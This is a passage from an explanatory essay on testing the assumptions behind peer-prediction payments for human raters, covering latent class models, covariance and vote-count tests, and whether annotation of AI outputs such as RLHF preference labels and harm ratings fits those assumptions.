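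Three raters can still produce reports that no version of the model fits, as in the forum with three communities. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) gives a way to detect dependence among just three classifiers, using equations for the exact counts in one sample.

With only two raters per task, the designer can use differences between tasks instead. Each type of task supplies three free frequencies. If the types differ in how often the truth is "yes" but the raters' confusion matrices stay the same, each new type adds only one unknown. Two types give six frequencies for six unknowns, and three types give nine for seven. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an application of the two-type version to 411 burglary and car-theft trials, with the judge and jury as the two raters. Spencer doubts that their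 error rates were constant, since cases vary in difficulty and strength of evidence.

### Comparing products of covariances

With a fourth rater, Dan, the simplest test needs only covariances between pairs. There are three ways to divide four raters into two pairs, and under the model each gives the same product:

Cov(A, B) × Cov(C, D) = Cov(A, C) × Cov(B, D) = Cov(A, D) × Cov(B, C) = [π(1 − π)]² × abcd.

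If Dan is also right 80% of the time and his errors are independent of the other raters' errors, the first product is 0.161 × 0.09 = 0.0145 and the other two are 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. With about 300 tasks labeled by all four raters, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference 80% of the time.

The test shows that something is wrong, but not which pair is responsible. The same reports would arise if Ann and Ben were right 90% of the time with independent errors, and Carol and Dan were right 72% of the time and shared some of their errors. In this example both explanations give the same 15 frequencies, so no other test on these four raters' reports could tell them apart. Adding a fifth rater with independent errors would let the designer identify Ann and Ben as the dependent pair, provided the designer knew that only one pair was dependent.

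Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues extended the idea to large groups in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015). For each pair of raters, they add up the gaps between such products over all choices of two other raters, and treat a high total as a sign of dependence. They applied this method to a competition in which more than 100 programs looked for mutations in DNA. Without labels, they found groups of dependent programs that resembled those visible once the organizers disclosed the true answers. Physicists still use the method to find dependent classifiers, as in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026).

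The test cannot detect a violation when all raters are alike. If the misleading feature fools all four raters, every covariance is 0.161 and the three products are equal. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the products also match whenever at least three of the four raters depend on the same hidden source, even if some follow it more closely than others. The test can also miss differences in difficulty between tasks. In the generalised Dawid–Skene model, a rater's factor on a task is her skill multiplied by a number that depends only on the task. Averaging over tasks therefore multiplies every covariance by the same constant, and the products stay equal even when the raters differ in skill.

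### Counting the votes

Vote counts can reveal dependence that doesn't show up in the covariances. In the earlier batch, half the tasks are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 55%. Four raters split two against two with probability 6 × 0.95² × 0.05² = 1.4% on an easy task and 6 × 0.55² × 0.45² = 36.8% on a hard one, for an average of 19.1%.

Any two of these raters agree as often as if everyone were right 82% of the time. But a model with that single accuracy predicts different vote counts:

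| How four raters vote | Easy and hard tasks | Single accuracy of 82% |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 47.4% | 45.4% |
| Three against one | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Two against two | 19.1% | 13.1% |

When tasks vary in difficulty, the hard ones produce more even splits and the easy ones more unanimous votes than a single-accuracy model predicts. About 200 tasks with four labels each would be enough to reject the single-accuracy model four times in five. Three raters can't distinguish it from a mix of hard and easy tasks, because both models predict a unanimous vote on exactly 55.75% of tasks. Three votes are enough to estimate one shared accuracy if the errors are independent (the "Rule of Three" in *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*), but not to test whether they are independent.

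Vote counts are suitable when each task goes to four raters chosen at random from a large crowd. The raters may differ in skill, but because every vote comes from the same pool, the model still predicts four independent votes with the pool's average error rates.

When raters differ and always work together, the designer can fit the full model and use what Egami and Shin call a parametric bootstrap, which means simulating many datasets from the fitted model and checking how often the model fits them as badly as it fits the real data. Egami and Shin also suggest repeating the final analysis with different sets of at least three raters, since all sets should give the same result up to sampling error. They warn that agreement doesn't prove independence, because sets of raters who are all alike would give the same result even if their ratings weren't independent.

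### What medical statistics learned

Doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease but no definitive one, or "gold standard". Medical statisticians therefore use the same model, which they call a latent class model. The tests are the raters, and the hidden truth is whether the patient has the disease. Statisticians have also tried to correct the model by adding terms for dependence between tests.

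In 2004, Albert and Dodd, in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this repair can fail without any warning. When there are few tests, models with different kinds of dependence may fit the data about equally well, yet the wrong one gives biased estimates of accuracy. The vote counts above show how this can happen. Each of these descriptions predicts the same counts for four raters:

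| Description of the tasks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half at 95%, half at 55% | 75% |
| 31% that everyone gets right, the rest at 69% | 79% |
| 51% at 95%, the rest no better than a coin toss | 73% |
| Half at 95%, half at 45% because they are misleading | 70% |

Telling the first three apart would require at least six raters per task, and no number of raters could distinguish the first from the last. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, which concerns tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to distinguish with ten tests or fewer.

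Later work found that researchers sometimes can't answer even the simpler question of whether errors are independent at all. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, concluded from simulations that violations large enough to matter may stay undetected. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which shared errors among people with the disease. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of accuracy, dependence, prevalence and sample size. Depending on the method used to check the model, it flagged a poor fit in 65% to 74% of datasets overall, but in only 42% to 59% of those with 500 patients.

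The methods were much worse at finding the dependent pair. Plots of the correlations that the model left unexplained identified the correct pair in only 12% of datasets, and wrongly identified the other two tests in 65%. In one setting, the dependent tests agreed on 87% of patients, and the model predicted 86% because it overestimated how accurate those tests were. It then predicted 79% agreement for the other two tests, which actually agreed on 82%, so the misfit appeared between the wrong pair. This is the same ambiguity as with Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan.

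Adding dependence to the model helps if the statistician knows which pairs are dependent. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026), Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues found large improvements over the independence model when they included the correct pairs. When they used the model to search for the pairs, the calculations often failed to converge if the dependence was complex. This is a reason for a designer to use outside knowledge about the raters, such as who attended the same training. Still, according to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

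Spencer raises a more basic problem, which is that the hidden class a model finds may not be the truth. Under fairly general conditions, he explains, the model in effect chooses the class that makes the tests look most accurate. He compares its estimates with real error rates for three hearing tests on 666 people, using data from Pepe and Janes:

| Test | False alarms: model / real | Missed cases: model / real |
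|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% / 40.1% | 15.9% / 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% / 36.0% | 23.8% / 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% / 53.7% | 10.2% / 24.9% |

His other example is a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade, with the question worded in three ways. For one wording, the model estimated that 2.1% of those with such a grade had not reported it. University records showed that the figure was 26.2%. Graduates who hid or forgot a bad grade presumably did so however the question was worded, and the model treated their consistent denials as correct.

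### Checking whether tasks are alike

Similarity is easier to examine, because a designer can compare groups of tasks directly. The first comparison is between task types, and it should cover both the Delta matrices and how often raters give each answer. Either one alone can miss a difference, as the earlier examples show:

| Task type | "Yes" reports | Delta entry for matching labels |
|---|---|---|
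| Italian restaurants | 74% | 0.032 |
| Burger bars | 26% | 0.032 |
| Easy tasks | 50% | 0.203 |
| Hard tasks | 50% | 0.003 |

Only the frequencies differ between the two kinds of restaurant, and only the Delta matrices differ between easy and hard tasks.

The designer can also compare reports on early tasks with reports on late ones. If every rater works through the tasks in the same order, a difference may come from the tasks, for example because a news event changed what people were posting. If each rater has a separate random order, early and late tasks are alike on average, so a difference suggests that the raters changed through practice or fatigue.

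Some differences will arise by chance, and reshuffling the type labels shows how large these tend to be. The designer measures the difference between, for example, Italian restaurants and burger bars, then randomly reassigns the labels among the tasks and measures it again, perhaps a thousand times. If the real difference exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. All the reports on a task must stay together, because they depend on each other. When there are many types, some pair will probably look unusual by luck, so the designer should compare the largest real difference with the largest one in each reshuffle.

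The same method can test whether tasks are independent. In the example of calm and heated threads, Ann's report on one post and Ben's report on a different post in the same thread have a covariance of 0.058. If the tasks were independent, the covariance would be zero. Reshuffling posts among the threads shows how far from zero a measured covariance would fall by chance.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of similarity, because a small sample can miss a large difference. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) addresses this problem with an equivalence test when it uses reshuffling to check whether human coders' errors are independent. The test assumes dependence unless the data rule it out. To apply such a test to task types, the designer would first set a tolerable difference. Showing that the "yes" rates of two types are within five percentage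 points of each other takes about 1,700 tasks of each type, with one report per task, even if the true rates are identical and near 50%.

These checks cover only the types the designer has thought of. A designer without a list of types could instead train a simple model to predict reports from features visible at a glance, such as a post's length or a restaurant's cuisine. If the model predicts well on new tasks, raters could make the same predictions before doing any work. But similarity depends on what raters believe, and they may notice something the designer never recorded.

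### What a few known answers add

If the designer knows some true answers, two raters are enough to test for shared errors. The designer separates the tasks where the truth is "yes" from those where it is "no" and checks whether the raters' errors are correlated within each group. If Ann and Ben share the misleading feature, a test with about 50 known answers would detect it four times in five. Detecting the weaker dependence that comes from mixing easy and hard tasks would take about 180.

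Known answers also help identify the right explanation when several fit equally well. Ann's accuracy on 100 known tasks would usually show whether she is right 80% or 90% of the time, and so whether the dependent pair is Ann and Ben or Carol and Dan. In follow-up work summarized in the NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd found that knowing the answers to a small percentage of tasks makes accuracy estimates insensitive to the form of dependence the statistician assumes.

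The known answers must come from a random sample of the tasks, or from one whose selection probabilities the designer knows. If they come only from tasks that experts found easy to settle, they won't reveal the errors that raters share on hard ones. Egami and Shin point out that a small sample may fail to detect dependence but can still correct the final estimates, without any assumption about the raters' errors.

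They also ran a test without known answers, using labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials. With only three raters, estimation used all the information in the labels, leaving none to test independence. Every complaint also had an expert label, so they could check the results. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the benchmark 86% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from a method that used 500 of the expert labels.

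### When raters are paid for their reports

All the tests that work without known answers examine reports, and raters paid by the mechanism choose what to report. Raters who answer by tossing a coin pass the covariance-product test because all their covariances are zero. They also give each answer equally often on every type of task, so their reports make the tasks look exactly alike.

Copiers can pass these tests and appear highly accurate. In the earlier example, the language model's runs vary at random around one underlying answer. Given that answer, the copied labels are independent, so the Dawid–Skene model fits them exactly, but with the language model's underlying answer in place of the truth. In every test based on vote counts or covariances, the raters will then appear to be right 95% of the time and to share no errors, even if more raters or tasks are added.

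A designer could run the tests on reports from a trial period with flat pay, but raters may behave differently once their pay depends on agreement. Tasks with known answers are more useful here, if raters can't recognize them. The copied labels in that example were right only 60% of the time, so a copier would get about 12 of 20 such tasks right, while the fitted model predicts 19.

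## Does the annotation of AI outputs satisfy the assumptions?

People who annotate AI outputs mainly choose the better of two responses to a prompt, grade content on a scale, mark content that is harmful or breaks a policy, and check whether claims are true. Companies use these labels to evaluate language models and to train them, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model learns to predict raters' choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

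Peer prediction needs at least two raters on the same task, and several well-known datasets don't have them. For *PRISM*, 1,500 people in 75 countries each held their own conversations with language models and gave ratings (*PRISM-X*, 2026). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that *PRISM* has one rater per prompt, as does HH, an earlier dataset of 169,352 comparisons. The evidence below comes mostly from datasets in which several people judged the same item.

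### Do the tasks look alike?

When raters compare two responses, the designer can make the tasks alike in one respect by tossing a coin to decide which response comes first. "First" and "second" are then equally likely to be the right answer for every pair. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters compared responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the average over 40,476 pairs was −0.003.

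Pairs can still differ in how much raters agree about them. Most datasets report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The numerator is what two honest raters earn on average when identical reports count. For an evenly split choice between two responses, their score is therefore half of kappa. (The figures below use a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, so the conversion is only rough for them.)

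| Subject in HelpSteer3 | Average response length | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1,734 characters | 0.896 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 1,700 characters | 0.894 |
| Computer code | 2,101 characters | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | 1,157 characters | 0.857 |

These subjects look very similar, but Wang and colleagues calculated agreement after removing much of the disagreement. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

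Raters agree much less when labels are unfiltered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained every rater's labels for HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, and for MultiPref, which supplied the preference data in the earlier tests on copying from language models. Kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Raters preferred different responses on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting those where all preferences were slight. Honest raters would earn about 0.13 points at a kappa of 0.268, compared with 0.45 at 0.89.

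The researchers also read samples of the disagreements and recorded their causes. A single disagreement could have several causes. The last column is inferred from the descriptions of the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | When a rater can notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% | At a glance |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | At a glance |
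| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% | After reading the prompt |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% | After reading the prompt |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | After reading the responses |
| Two different refusals to answer | 20% | 0% | After skimming the responses |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% | Often only after checking |

So raters can often tell before judging a pair that it will be contentious. As with the blurred images earlier, they have little to gain from working on such pairs.

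Raters can also avoid the work altogether by always choosing the longer response. Suppose the longer response is the better one in 65% of pairs. These raters would then be right 65% of the time, compared with, say, 70% for careful raters. The designer can counter this strategy by choosing as penalty tasks only pairs in which the longer response is on the same side as in the bonus task.

| What the raters do | Penalties from all pairs | Penalties matched by the longer side |
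|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 0.08 | 0.073 |
| One judges, one picks the longer response | 0.06 | 0 |
| Both pick the longer response | 0.50 | 0 |

Matching on length barely reduces honest raters' rewards here, and raters stop gaining from picking the longer response. But as with cuisine earlier, matching removes only the length cue, not any others that raters might share.

Harm ratings depend even more on a prompt's visible features. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A model that used only features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27% of the variation in individual ratings. Raters who notice the same features can give each topic its usual rating. Raters also disagreed more about prompts of medium to fairly high harm than about clearly harmless ones, so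 the prompts vary in difficulty too.

Careful reading may not increase agreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to record which parts of two responses raters read, and did not find more disagreement when raters read less of a response. If that holds generally, paying raters for agreement gives them little reason to read to the end.

### Do raters fall into groups?

The clustering mechanism of Agarwal and colleagues works best if raters belong to a few distinct groups. Some differences in how people rate AI outputs follow their backgrounds. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 language models in conversations of their own. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.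 One model came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

Age can shift average rankings and still predict individual labels poorly. In *PluriHarms*, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. These figures are low partly because the prompts were chosen to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so differences between prompts account for much of the variation.

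Values don't seem to form separate clusters either. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country but were spread around a single central peak. With this kind of distribution, any boundary between groups will separate people who are almost alike.

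A designer can easily group raters by the company that supplied them. In HelpSteer3, the raters from one supplier mostly said that a response was "better", while those from another more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained their raters differently, though the second supplier's prompts may also have been easier. If the difference comes from training, the designer needs a separate score matrix for each supplier and for the two combined.

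For yes/no choices, a single matrix works unless some raters' labels are negatively related. This could happen if raters have opposite tastes in length. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time when length doesn't affect their choice, but one prefers long responses and the other short ones. If length alone decides their choice on more than about 26% of pairs of responses, they will agree less than half the time, and both would lose by reporting honestly. The positive kappas show that most pairs of raters are not like this, but because the kappas are averages, a minority of pairs could be.

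The designer would have trouble identifying that minority from the reports. MultiPref had 227 raters and four labels for each pair of responses (*ResponseRank*, 2025), so two raters share only 2.4 tasks on average.

Some disagreement may also be random error. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations from a diverse pool of raters, but still calls for more work to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

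### What influences do raters share?

Instructions are the most obvious influence that raters share. The HelpSteer3 guidelines required raters to penalise responses in the wrong language and code without enough comments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes stronger guidance at OpenAI, where the InstructGPT researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

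Raters can share preferences without any instructions. *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier evidence that raters as a whole favour longer responses, although individuals often disagree about how long a response should be. Petrova and colleagues cite Hosking and others (2024), who found that human feedback gives too little weight to factual errors and is biased by assertive wording.

Little is known about how much these shared biases add to agreement among human annotators. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) considers people who predict how members of some group would judge an item. It assumes, without measuring it, that their errors can remain correlated because people from the same culture share norms and media. HelpSteer3 also prohibited raters from using language models, the shared source discussed earlier.

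The responses may limit which preferences raters can express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 21 language models tended to give answers with similar values. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four responses from the same model favoured tradition or favoured security over self-expression. A rater who would prefer such a response can't choose one, and must decide on some other basis, such as style.

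### Do raters have stable opinions?

All of this assumes that raters have an opinion to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in PRISM and *PluriHarms* where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They counted the two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs were inconsistent, or 20%. In 44 of these, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. The researchers sorted these 44 by the most likely reason:

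| Reason for the conflicting ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rater had no real opinion | 25 |
| The rater formed an opinion on the spot, and formed a different one the next time | 14 |
| The rater misread the task or made some other measurement error | 4 |
| The rater had a real but unsettled opinion | 1 |

One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers selected these cases for their conflicting ratings, so the table shows why raters contradict themselves but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

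In *PluriHarms*, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts. In three of these pairs, the two prompts made the same request in different words. On those, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

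These inconsistencies affected the overall results. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the 150 prompts, or about 28.

This effect may look larger in these data than it would elsewhere. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes many borderline prompts, and 64% come from the middle three of its eleven levels of harm. Removing any large group of raters would change some close votes. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. The 13.2-point gap is between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

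A rater who contradicts herself at random adds noise. The theorem still holds, but she and her peers earn less. A greeting that nobody has an opinion about has the same effect as a visibly hard task. A change in wording that shifts many raters' answers the same way creates a shared error. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the designer can't easily screen for inconsistent raters beforehand.

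### What would count as the true answer?

Even a stable opinion is right or wrong only if there is something it is supposed to match. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have, and conditional independence means something different for each.

In the first role, which he calls extension, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. The true answer is then what the designers would have said, so it makes sense to ask whether raters' errors are independent given that answer. An ambiguous guideline that everyone misreads in the same way is a source of error, but advice in a shared chat room need not be, because it brings everyone closer to the designers' view.

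Raters can also supply evidence. When the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, conditional independence has its usual meaning.

When the evidence concerns a community's opinion, the hidden quantity is a share of people instead of a single answer. Suppose a share p of the population finds a post offensive. If the designer picks two people at random and they report their own views, their reports are independent given p. With identical reports counting as agreement, their average score is

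2 × Var(p),

where the variance is across posts. If half the posts offend 70% of people and the other half offend 30%, the score is 0.08. If every post divides the population equally, it is zero, however sincerely people answer. Agreement then depends on how opinion varies from post to post. It doesn't show that a rater is accurate, since someone with a minority view has made no mistake.

In the role that Coyne calls authority, raters settle a question because they represent the public. He suggests this role for questions such as whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. No correct answer exists apart from the raters' decision, so it makes no sense to ask whether their errors are independent. Raters could still influence each other, which might be a separate reason to keep them apart.

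Coyne concludes that measuring agreement is a sensible check when annotators are asked to apply the designers' judgment or report facts, but not when they are asked for community opinion or given authority to decide. Payments based on agreement can still reward people for looking at the task, but a designer who treats high earners as better raters assumes that a true answer exists.

Many projects don't make the rater's role clear. OpenAI asked InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, her own values or the community's standards. Raters who interpret it differently are effectively doing different tasks, and he suggests that this may partly explain why agreement is often low. In its early work on RLHF, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves,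 but also discussed hard cases with them in a shared channel.

### Which kinds of annotation come closest?

None of these studies paid raters by peer prediction, so the verdicts below are inferences from the labels they collected.

| Kind of work | What the truth could be | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | The fact itself | Difficulty varies, and confident wording can mislead everyone | Conditional independence makes sense but is doubtful |
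| Marking content that breaks a written policy | The designers' reading of the policy | The topic often gives away the usual answer | The closest fit, if penalties match the topic |
| Marking content as offensive, without a policy | The community's opinion | People may hold opposite views | Can reward attention, but not measure accuracy |
| Choosing the better response | Correctness for some pairs, taste for others | Visible length and format, and mixed tastes | A partial fit |
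| Grading on a scale | Depends on what the grade measures | Raters use the scale differently and contradict themselves | A poor fit |

Marking policy violations comes closest to satisfying the assumptions because there are only two labels, the designers can say what the right answer is, and most raters who understand the policy will do better than chance. But violations are often rare, which lowers the score, as in the earlier forum example.

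Asking which of two responses is better combines questions of fact and taste. Raters can be wrong if one response contains a false claim, but they may simply disagree if the responses differ only in length or tone. The designer can separate these questions by asking about accuracy and style in different tasks, as Coyne recommends. But two responses may then rarely differ on some of the qualities being rated. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, and only 10% of the time on which model was better overall.

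### What can a project arrange?

A project can satisfy some of the assumptions by design:

- It can assign tasks at random, shuffle them separately for each rater and randomise which response comes first.
- It can hide usernames, file names and the names of the models, which removes cues that raters could use to coordinate.
- It can draw penalty tasks from the same subject and type of request, with the longer response on the same side.
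- It can tell raters whether to apply a policy, judge a fact or give their own opinion.

No project can hide the content from raters, because they have to read it, so they will always be able to see that one prompt is a greeting and another is a difficult question about tax law. Random assignment doesn't make the two equally hard or remove a belief that most raters share. A payment rule also can't supply a true answer to a question of taste.

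Typical workloads are also small for payments this noisy. In the example with the longer response, with one pair of penalty tasks per bonus task, an honest rater needs about 370 bonus tasks before her expected total is two standard deviations above zero. The median rater in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released, made 67 comparisons. After 67 bonus tasks, an honest rater would have about a one in five chance of a total of zero or less.

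### Would known answers work better?

The main alternative is to check some of each rater's work directly. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call expert checks the usual method in the industry, but argue that such checks work poorly for preferences because a careful rater may disagree with the expert. In their model, a rater gives a careful judgment with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. They calculated the fewest checks that could reliably identify raters who don't try often enough. On three of four datasets, this took 100 to 500 checks per rater, even if the expert knew exactly how the population divided on each pair. They consider this impractical when a rater produces about 1,000 labels a week.

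They recommend giving a rater some of the same tasks twice and checking whether her answers match. The table applies their model to a rater who guesses on a fifth of her tasks. The figures for the expert check are based on the assumptions that, in each pair, 75% of people prefer the same response and that the expert is a random member of that population. The last column gives the number of checks needed to tell this rater from a careful one, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

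| Method | Careful rater's matches | Matches of a rater who guesses on a fifth | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the expert's own choice | 62.5% | 60% | about 4,100 |
| Repeat tasks, if careful raters contradict themselves 5% of the time | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| Repeat tasks, if careful raters contradict themselves 20% of the time | 80% | 74% | about 530 |
| Use clear questions that careful raters get right 95% of the time | 95% | 86% | about 110 |

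The first row also applies to peer prediction, because a peer's opinion varies as much as this expert's. Subtracting the penalty makes the comparison even noisier.

A serious weakness of repeating tasks is that it doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer response, because she never contradicts herself. In the model of Liu and colleagues, careless raters only choose at random, so the model doesn't cover this strategy. Some careful raters may also fail the checks if they are as inconsistent as those in PRISM.

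Questions with known answers can catch a rater who relies on length, if the longer response is clearly worse in some of them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends choosing questions that have a clear answer and look like any other task. The paper suggests using a model trained on human preferences to find the pairs it predicts with the most confidence, then having people review them. On most of the six datasets tested, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence.

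The paper's experiment, with 90 people on the recruitment site Prolific, compared these questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The gap in accuracy on other tasks between raters who passed and raters who failed was larger for the realistic questions, so they were better at identifying careful raters. The experiment doesn't show how much a bonus for passing improves anyone's work.

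The two criteria also conflict. Pairs with clear answers are easier than average, so a rater who works on easy pairs and guesses on hard ones can pass. A rater who copies a language model may also pass, because a model helped choose the questions. For factual questions, a designer can reduce this problem by having experts establish the answers to some hard questions, or by planting errors as Yin and colleagues do, but matters of pure taste have no hard questions with known answers.

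A few questions are not enough, because raters may learn to recognise them. The paper suggests using between a few tens and a hundred. How the results affect pay also matters. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing with pay that rises in proportion to a rater's measured quality. Proportional pay rewards every improvement, whereas a rater who is sure of getting the fixed bonus has no reason to try harder. With n checks, the company's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) under the fixed bonus and as 1/n under proportional pay.

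None of these checks works well when users rate responses to their own questions, as ChatGPT sometimes asks them to. The company doesn't choose the questions and can't expect users to answer them twice. Peer prediction doesn't work here either, because nobody else rates the same pair. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead take the two responses from models of unequal strength. If attentive users choose the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

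1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.7, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time appears to be paying attention half the time. But she may be fully attentive and ask questions on which that model is better only 60% of the time. For most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels.

None of the datasets described here is known to have paid its raters by peer prediction. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country, and used training, attention tests and human review to maintain quality. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour and removed participants whom a language model had warned three times for low effort. Companies may use payment rules that they haven't published.

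## Can comparisons of AI outputs be elicited under weaker assumptions?

When raters compare several responses to the same prompt, their tasks overlap. If response X beats Y and Y beats Z, X will probably beat Z too, so the third comparison is not independent of the first two. Ordinary multi-task peer prediction requires independent tasks. A designer could take the penalty tasks from other prompts, but those may differ in subject or difficulty.

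*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses the overlap to set the payment. It assumes that the responses, rather than the comparisons, look alike in advance. A rater who hasn't yet read X and Y must have no reason to expect one to beat the other.

### Scoring one comparison with two others

Suppose Ann compares X with Y, Ben compares Z with Y, and Carol compares Z with X. Two raters count as agreeing if both choose the first response in their pair, or both choose the second. Ann gains two points if she agrees with Ben and loses two if she agrees with Carol. (This is the original bonus and penalty on a doubled scale.)

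If Ann prefers X, X is probably good and Y is probably poor. A third response is therefore more likely to beat Y than to beat X, so Ben is more likely than Carol to agree with her.

| Ben prefers | Carol prefers | Ann's score if she chooses X | Ann's score if she chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z to Y | X to Z | 2 | −2 |
| Y to Z | Z to X | −2 | 2 |
| Z to Y | Z to X | 0 | 0 |
| Y to Z | X to Z | 0 | 0 |

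Ann's score depends on her choice only when Ben and Carol together place Z between X and Y. She then gains if her choice fits that order and loses if it completes a cycle, such as X over Z, Z over Y and Y over X.

Each pair needs only one rater, but the designer must also buy the other two comparisons in the triangle. Adding any that are missing from the list of comparisons makes it at most six times as long.

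### Why honesty pays

The proof relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If X beats Y more than half the time and Y beats Z more than half the time, then X must beat Z more often than X beats Y and more often than Y beats Z. In other words, raters must find it easier to order two responses that are further apart.

This gives the three raters' signals a property that Chen and colleagues call uniform dominance. Whichever response Ann prefers, Ben is more likely than Carol to agree with her:

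P(Ben agrees | Ann's signal) > P(Carol agrees | Ann's signal).

To see why, let Q(X, Y) be the probability that X beats Y minus the probability that Y beats X. If the raters' choices are independent once the qualities are fixed, Ann's expected score for honest reporting is

Q(X, Y) × [Q(Z, Y) − Q(Z, X)].

Suppose X is really better than Y, so the first factor is positive. The second is positive if Z has a better chance against Y than against X. If Z lies between them, it does, since it usually beats Y and loses to X. If Z is the best or the worst of the three, strong transitivity implies that it beats Y more often than it beats X. The same reasoning applies if Y is better.

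The product is therefore positive however the responses rank in quality. Because the responses look alike beforehand, the case in which Ann prefers X mirrors the case in which she prefers Y, so honesty is best in both.

If the other raters are honest, a rater who reverses her choice or guesses earns strictly less than if she were honest. Among equilibria in which everyone uses the same rule, none pays more than honesty, though reversing every choice pays the same. Raters who use different rules might earn more together, but Chen and colleagues think this would take complex coordination.

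### An example with three responses

Suppose the three responses have qualities 2, 1 and 0, but raters don't know which is which. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that X beats Y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(quality of X − quality of Y))).

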